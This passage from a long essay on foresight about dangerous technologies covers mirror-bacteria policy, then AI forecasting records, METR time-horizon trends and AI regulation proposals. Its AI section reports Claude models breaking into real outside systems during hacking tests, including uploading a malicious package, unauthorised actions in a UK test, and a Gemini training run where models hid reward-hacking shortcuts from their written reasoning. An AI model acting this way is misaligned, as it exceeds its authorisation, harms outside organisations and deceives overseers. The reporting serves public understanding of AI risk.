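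The world would lose little by not making mirror bacteria. Their main suggested use is to produce mirror molecules, which last longer in the body than ordinary drugs, and WHO expects that chemists could make enough of these without the bacteria. Imperiale and Casadevall judge that the bacteria fail two of their three tests for dangerous research, because humanity does not need them to deal with a serious threat and nobody can be sure of keeping the risk small. The bacteria pass only the third test, careful discussion by experts, while the molecules mostly pass all three.

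Critics of a broad ban have a stronger case, because stopping all research on mirror molecules would block promising medicines and, according to the British notes, leave the country less able to manage the danger. Adamala and colleagues had already proposed a narrower rule that would forbid work aimed at creating mirror bacteria and restrict a few steps close to that goal. The remaining disagreement is about exactly which work such a rule should cover.

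### From a warning to a rule

Since the warning, scientists have discussed it at meetings held by the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the US National Academies and the University of Manchester, among others. In a brief quoted by UNU, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board says that mirror life could in some scenarios pose "a catastrophic threat to humanity", and calls for policy well before mirror life becomes feasible. WHO published its own guidance in February 2026.

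The United States went furthest. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, ends federal funding for several kinds of research. According to a summary by Clemson University, these explicitly include creating "mirror organisms". Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November. Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from new federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

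The rule covers only funding, so it does not bind a company or a rich individual paying for the work privately. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over the policy, says that the administration would need Congress to pass a law to bind them, and that no government had yet legislated against mirror life. It also describes complaints about vague wording in the rest of the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the policy might turn out either too loose or too strict. The mirror clause is fairly clear by comparison, but its future may depend on that of the whole policy, which is much more disputed.

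Britain has so far promised less. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy*, a progress report published in July 2026, names mirror biology as a longer-term risk and commits the government to working with experts to understand it.

### Why people saw this one coming

Collingridge thought that by the time people understand a technology's faults, they can no longer change it easily. With mirror bacteria, people understood the likely danger when stopping meant only giving up a plan. Four conditions made this possible: the first good analysis came long before anyone could build the bacteria, few people could have tried, little money or power depended on the result, and biologists could work out the danger from what they already knew.

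| Danger | When the warning came | Who could cause it | What they stood to gain | Could known science reveal it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignition of the atmosphere | 3 years before the first test | One wartime project | Victory | Yes |
| Ozone loss from CFCs | 44 years after the first demonstration | A few large companies | A profitable industry | Not until about 1970 |
| Recombinant DNA | About a year after the method | Dozens of laboratories, soon thousands | Little at first, then a great deal | Only in part |
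| Mirror bacteria | Probably at least 10 years before | Nobody yet | Very little | To a large extent |

Only the last row meets all four conditions. If each condition held for one technology in three, independently of the others, all four would hold for one in 81. But the conditions tend to occur together, because a project that promises little profit attracts few builders and proceeds slowly. The combination is therefore more common than one in 81, but mirror bacteria are also an easier test than they seem, because little is lost by giving up a technology that hardly anyone is in a hurry to build.

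These conditions may also not last. If the cost of building mirror bacteria halved every three years, it would fall from half a billion dollars to about half a million in thirty years, and many more groups could afford to build them. According to the British progress report, AI and automated laboratories are likely to speed up biology in general and could, over time, bring significant advances in mirror biology. A voluntary agreement among a few dozen specialists would then no longer be enough.

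Foresight has therefore come before capability in this case, but nobody can yet say whether it will prevent a disaster. Scientists went ahead with the experiments that were feared in 1974 and learned that the fears were exaggerated. If everyone follows the advice about mirror bacteria, no one will find out for certain whether they avoided a real danger or gave up a harmless technology, so later generations might tire of the rule.

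### Whether the warning spreads the idea

A warning that helps careful people avoid a danger can also give malicious people ideas. There is some evidence of this. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who went on to lead al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 message that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A reporter later found the message on a computer in Kabul.

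Whether publishing a warning does more good than harm depends on whether well-meaning scientists or attackers are more likely to cause the harm. Suppose that without a warning there is a 20 per cent chance that well-meaning scientists would build mirror bacteria within fifty years. If the warning cuts this to 2 per cent and adds a 1 per cent chance that an attacker builds them, the total risk falls from 20 per cent to 3 per cent. Suppose instead that the danger is a poison that anyone could mix at home but almost nobody would mix by accident. A public warning might prevent a 1 per cent chance of an accident and create a 10 per cent chance of an attack. Early warnings about difficult technologies are usually like the first example. The idea of mirror life was also in print long before 2024, and the signatories could not have persuaded funders and laboratories around the world in secret.

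The same problem affects research into the remaining doubts. Some gaps in knowledge concern how dangerous mirror bacteria would be, but others are what prevents anyone from making them, so filling those would bring the danger closer. Adamala and colleagues recommend studying how mirror molecules affect the immune system, in open international projects that never make the organisms or take the key steps towards making them. Detection is also fairly safe to study. According to the British notes, current surveillance could not detect mirror life at all, because it recognises only molecules of natural handedness. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, published in October 2026, examines a way of detecting it with light, which would help people contain mirror bacteria but be of little use in building them.

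## How well AI's progress and behaviour have been predicted, since 2022

Artificial intelligence clearly meets only one of the four conditions that let biologists see the danger of mirror bacteria in time. The warning came early, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that would design better machines. But many companies and states can now build advanced AI, they expect to profit enormously from it, and nobody can predict from known science how a new model will behave. Ord ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the coming century, at about 1 in 10.

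AI could also increase both capability and foresight. A machine that does research can discover new ways to cause harm and can also find the flaw in a plan before anyone carries it out. People have made many forecasts about AI with specific dates since 2022, so we can check how good their foresight has been.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. 89 experts on subjects related to existential risk and 80 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future) answered 172 questions in four stages. The organisers encouraged persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts, to see whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds.

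Experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the risk of human extinction from AI after months of debate. The median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on 38 of the shorter-range questions that now have answers. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also did better than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across these four questions, experts gave the actual outcome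 an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

It is tempting to conclude that the experts were right about extinction too. We can divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each of the four outcomes and multiply the results:

$$\frac{21.4}{9.3}\times\frac{25}{7.2}\times\frac{43.5}{20.1}\times\frac{8.6}{2.3}\approx 65$$

Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts' view of AI progress by 65 to 1. But multiplying the odds from the four surprises assumes that they were independent, and all four depended on how quickly language models would improve. If we count them as a single surprise, the odds fall to between about 2 and 4 to 1. These odds also concern the speed of progress, and someone who correctly predicted a gold medal could still be quite wrong about extinction.

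Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The tournament therefore gives little reason to prefer either estimate, 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent, over the other.

### Almost everyone expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

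| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When will AI solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics? | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024) | September 2026 |
| What will AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026? | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| What will OpenAI and Anthropic together earn, as a yearly rate, by the end of 2026? | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
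| What will a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost in 2024? | $3.50 (experts), $4.50 (superforecasters) | $7.50 |

The last row, from the 2022 tournament, shows that forecasters do not underestimate every technology. They also did well on some questions about AI. Todd and most others correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on national income or employment by now.

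Todd thinks he went wrong mainly because progress had sped up in 2024 and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. In the 2022 tournament, too, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Extending trends would therefore have provided part of the missing foresight. A trend line can show roughly when a test score will reach 90 per cent, but not what people will do with a model that scores so well, or what the model will do.

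### Why progress is getting harder to measure

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold each year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

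Longer horizons are harder to measure. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it has to estimate how long a person would take. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was estimated at 12 hours but could plausibly have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66. In January 2026 Cotra had predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. By March this seemed much too low to her. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is within her original range, but it was measured on different tasks, so it is still hard to say whether her January prediction was wrong.

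Other checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. Tenfold increases in the horizon may also not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

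Tasks that call for judgement are harder still to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while those of a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

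The doubling time matters for foresight because governments respond slowly. If a government takes two years to pass and enforce a law, the tasks AI can complete would become about a hundred times longer in that time at the present rate. At the rate from 2019 to 2025, a little under two doublings a year, they would become less than 16 times longer. A law written for one generation of models would then apply to a very different one, although the length of a task does not measure danger.

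### Models that did what nobody wanted

People also need to predict what a model will do with its abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems belonging to other organisations. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. They discounted evidence that the systems were real and carried on with the task. One, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

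Anthropic discovered the break-ins slowly. It first searched about 141,000 test records and reported three cases on 30 July. In August it came across a batch of records that the search had missed, which included a fourth case, from January. It then searched some 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic could have expected part of this. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blames a security failure and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in reports on earlier models, so it knew that its models might behave recklessly, but it did not know about the security failure. That failure does not explain everything, because in a separate test the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took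 a series of actions there that nobody had authorised.

Google had a different kind of accident while training a model. Models sometimes earn a good score by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly, so engineers penalise shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that in one training run Google mistakenly applied the penalty to the reasoning the model wrote before answering as well. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often, which looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google already knew that penalising written reasoning could have this effect and avoids it for that reason, but failed to notice that it was doing so in this run.

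Neither case shows a path to extinction. The break-ins barely passed the first of the three barriers between a danger and extinction, because they harmed particular organisations, did not spread across the world and killed nobody. To threaten everyone, an AI would also have to keep running while people tried to stop it, and have a way to kill people far from any computer.

A civilisation can learn from small accidents like the break-ins, and Anthropic did change its security afterwards. Google's accident is more worrying for anyone who relies on trial and error, because the penalty removed the visible signs of a fault but left much of the fault in place. Engineers who judged by those signs would have concluded that they had fixed it.

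### Whether obedient AI would be enough

Michael Nielsen, the physicist who imagined a planet covered in magnesium dust, argued in 2025 that superintelligence could endanger humanity even if engineers solved these problems and AI always did what its users wanted. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task and can also act in the physical world.

Nielsen starts by observing that deep knowledge of nature is useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to computer chips and modern materials, but it also helped produce nuclear weapons, and nobody could have developed the chips and materials without learning much of what the weapons required. Nature may also contain what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill everyone, or nearly everyone. This is the black ball of the vulnerable world hypothesis. Superintelligence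 might find such a recipe in years instead of centuries, and could then help people with little training follow it.

AI companies already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen doubts that these guardrails can last. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an openly available model to give much more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. Armies and some open-source developers will not want a model that withholds the truth. People also disagree about where the limits should be, whereas "understand the world as well as possible" is a clear goal that anyone can pursue.

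He concludes that alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities by making AI easier to sell, and doesn't prevent those capabilities from spreading. Companies will pay for the safety that customers want, but nobody has enough reason to pay for other kinds.

Sotos's model shows how much the guardrails could matter. If each person able to end a civilisation has a one in ten million chance of doing so each year, as in the earlier example, a civilisation with a thousand such people has a median survival time of about 6,900 years. If AI gives a million people the ability, the figure falls to 6.9 years. Guardrails that stopped 99 per cent of the million would raise it to about 690 years, but a single unguarded AI model that everybody could download would bring it back to 6.9.

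One reader of Nielsen's essay suggested giving AI a principle such as "do not develop technologies that human institutions cannot keep up with". He argued that people foresaw the nuclear chain reaction and the danger of mirror life well in advance, so a superintelligence should be able to do at least as well. In both examples, the harm followed fairly directly from how the technology would work, which makes them easier tests of foresight than CFCs. The principle would also help only if every powerful AI followed it.

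Another reader thought Nielsen had undervalued alignment, arguing that better laws and defences only delay disaster, whereas an aligned superintelligence could protect humanity more reliably than any human institution. Someone else replied that the superintelligence would have to replace those institutions, which would resist, and that in practice a state or a company would own it. Bostrom's surveillance state has a similar problem, because any system powerful enough to prevent every disaster could itself become a disaster.

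A third objection was that AI could kill everyone without any new recipe. If people put it in charge of ordinary robots and infrastructure, all the systems might one day act together and cut off what people need to live. Nielsen accepts that AI might escape control but thinks too much attention to this possibility has led many people to dismiss the whole danger.

Most of the harm in Nielsen's argument comes from people who cause it knowingly, such as members of a cult that wants to end the world. As with Bostrom's easy nukes, foresight could help mainly before the discovery, and AI would make such foresight harder by following many more lines of research at once.

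### The sceptics' case and the events since

Many researchers think all this is speculation. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, collected in September 2024. They found bold claims with little support, and definitions that treated AI as a rival mind with feelings or self-awareness. Few of the papers discussed who owns the computers, who would connect AI to power grids or weapons, and why society would allow it. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to study how people use AI now, since any future disaster would have to develop from that. The break-ins illustrate their point, because the outcome depended as much on a badly configured test as on the models.

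Another sceptic argued in November 2025 that the usual story of an AI catastrophe requires three things that nobody had observed: AI that keeps improving itself, AI that makes strategic plans of its own, and a deadly conflict of aims that engineers cannot fix. In the same article, the sceptic called AI models narrow tools and investment in them a bubble with disappointing revenues.

Parts of this are already out of date. Revenues have grown faster than superforecasters expected, and AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. There is also evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR examined Anthropic's research in October 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase (summarised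 in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Outsiders cannot easily check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A doubling of speed is also not yet a self-sustaining process, and nobody has observed the other two things on the sceptic's list in the form the catastrophe requires.

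The best recent evidence for the sceptics comes from AI companies' own data. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the METR trend with data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. An estimate based on the trend puts the length of task that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time at 26.7 hours in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes and 9 minutes respectively. Critics replied that some of the tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead.

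Unreliability of this kind is a serious problem for a company that wants to replace its engineers, but it protects less against misuse, because an attacker can keep trying. A method that works one time in a hundred has a 99.3 per cent chance of working at least once in 500 independent attempts. This assumes that each attempt takes few resources and that failures do not alert anyone, which is often true of computer attacks but much less often of biological ones. Naam's evidence therefore supports expecting slower change in ordinary work more strongly than it supports dismissing the danger.

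### Using AI to see further

AI has also become good at prediction itself. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat the best AI programs by 20 points per question in a regular contest on the website Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap in the summer of 2026 was 0.26 points, too small to count as a real difference. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual program. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes a similar result from July on another test, in which AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with them.

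To prevent a disaster, people mostly need answers to conditional questions, such as what will happen to the atmosphere if factories release a certain gas. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that nobody yet knows how well AI's forecasting success carries over to these questions. They are hard to score because only one of the two possible futures happens. Matching the best human forecasters is also a modest standard, since superforecasters were among those who most underestimated AI. Cheap forecasts would still be useful for ordinary planning and could show officials which assumptions matter most.

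AI has done more impressive work in finding hidden flaws. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that one of its models had broken part of the protection offered by HAWK, a method of signing digital documents that was meant to resist quantum computers and was a candidate to become an American standard. Experts had examined HAWK for two years. The model worked with one researcher for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, and found an attack that effectively halves the strength of the key. For a 128-bit key, this reduces the work of breaking it from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

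Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so the mistake was easy to correct. Collingridge would have wanted mistakes in every technology to be caught this early. The example is also relevant to argument error, because a safety case is more trustworthy if AI can find mistakes in it that experts missed.

There are two reasons not to expect the same success everywhere. The flaw in HAWK was mathematical, so the model could find it by reasoning and then check the answer. Reasoning alone would not have revealed what CFCs do to ozone, because in 1930 nobody had made the necessary measurements. The ability to find flaws also helps attackers, who would have gained from finding this one after banks and governments had adopted HAWK.

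AI will also speed up invention, and better foresight reduces the danger only if it improves faster than the number of technologies grows. Researchers would therefore have to use AI for checking at least as eagerly as companies use it for inventing, though checking usually earns less.

### Buying time

On 28 July 2026, the day Anthropic published the attack on HAWK, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies released an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI research, so that governments would have them if needed.

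In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws requiring companies to assess risks, admit outside testers and have evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block training that looked too risky. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

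At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a wait of 60 to 90 days covers about half to four fifths of one doubling. That is little time to understand a new kind of system, and it would seem especially short to someone like Mowshowitz, who thinks AI could be less than a year from running its own development. However, the wait would give testers a chance to find a model's hidden faults before they could spread to every model it helps to build.

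Rivals are a problem for any such rule. If the nearest competitor outside the law's reach were six months behind, two 90-day waits would use up the lead, and companies would then press the government to drop the rule. A delay is easier to accept than the bans von Neumann rejected, but states would still need to know that others were waiting too. This is probably why the employees asked for an international effort.

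Others distrust the motives behind these plans. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. In September, subscribers to several chatbots had already sued Anthropic and three rivals, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Large companies can afford inspections more easily than small ones. A rule that applied only to the most powerful models would reduce this advantage but not remove it. The fact that companies have an interest in a rule is not evidence that the danger is imaginary.

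The value of a wait depends on what testers can find during it. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the break-in of January 2026, more than twice the longest wait Amodei suggests. It found the missing records only because it was gathering material to share with METR, so his proposal for outside testers looks at least as valuable as the extra days.
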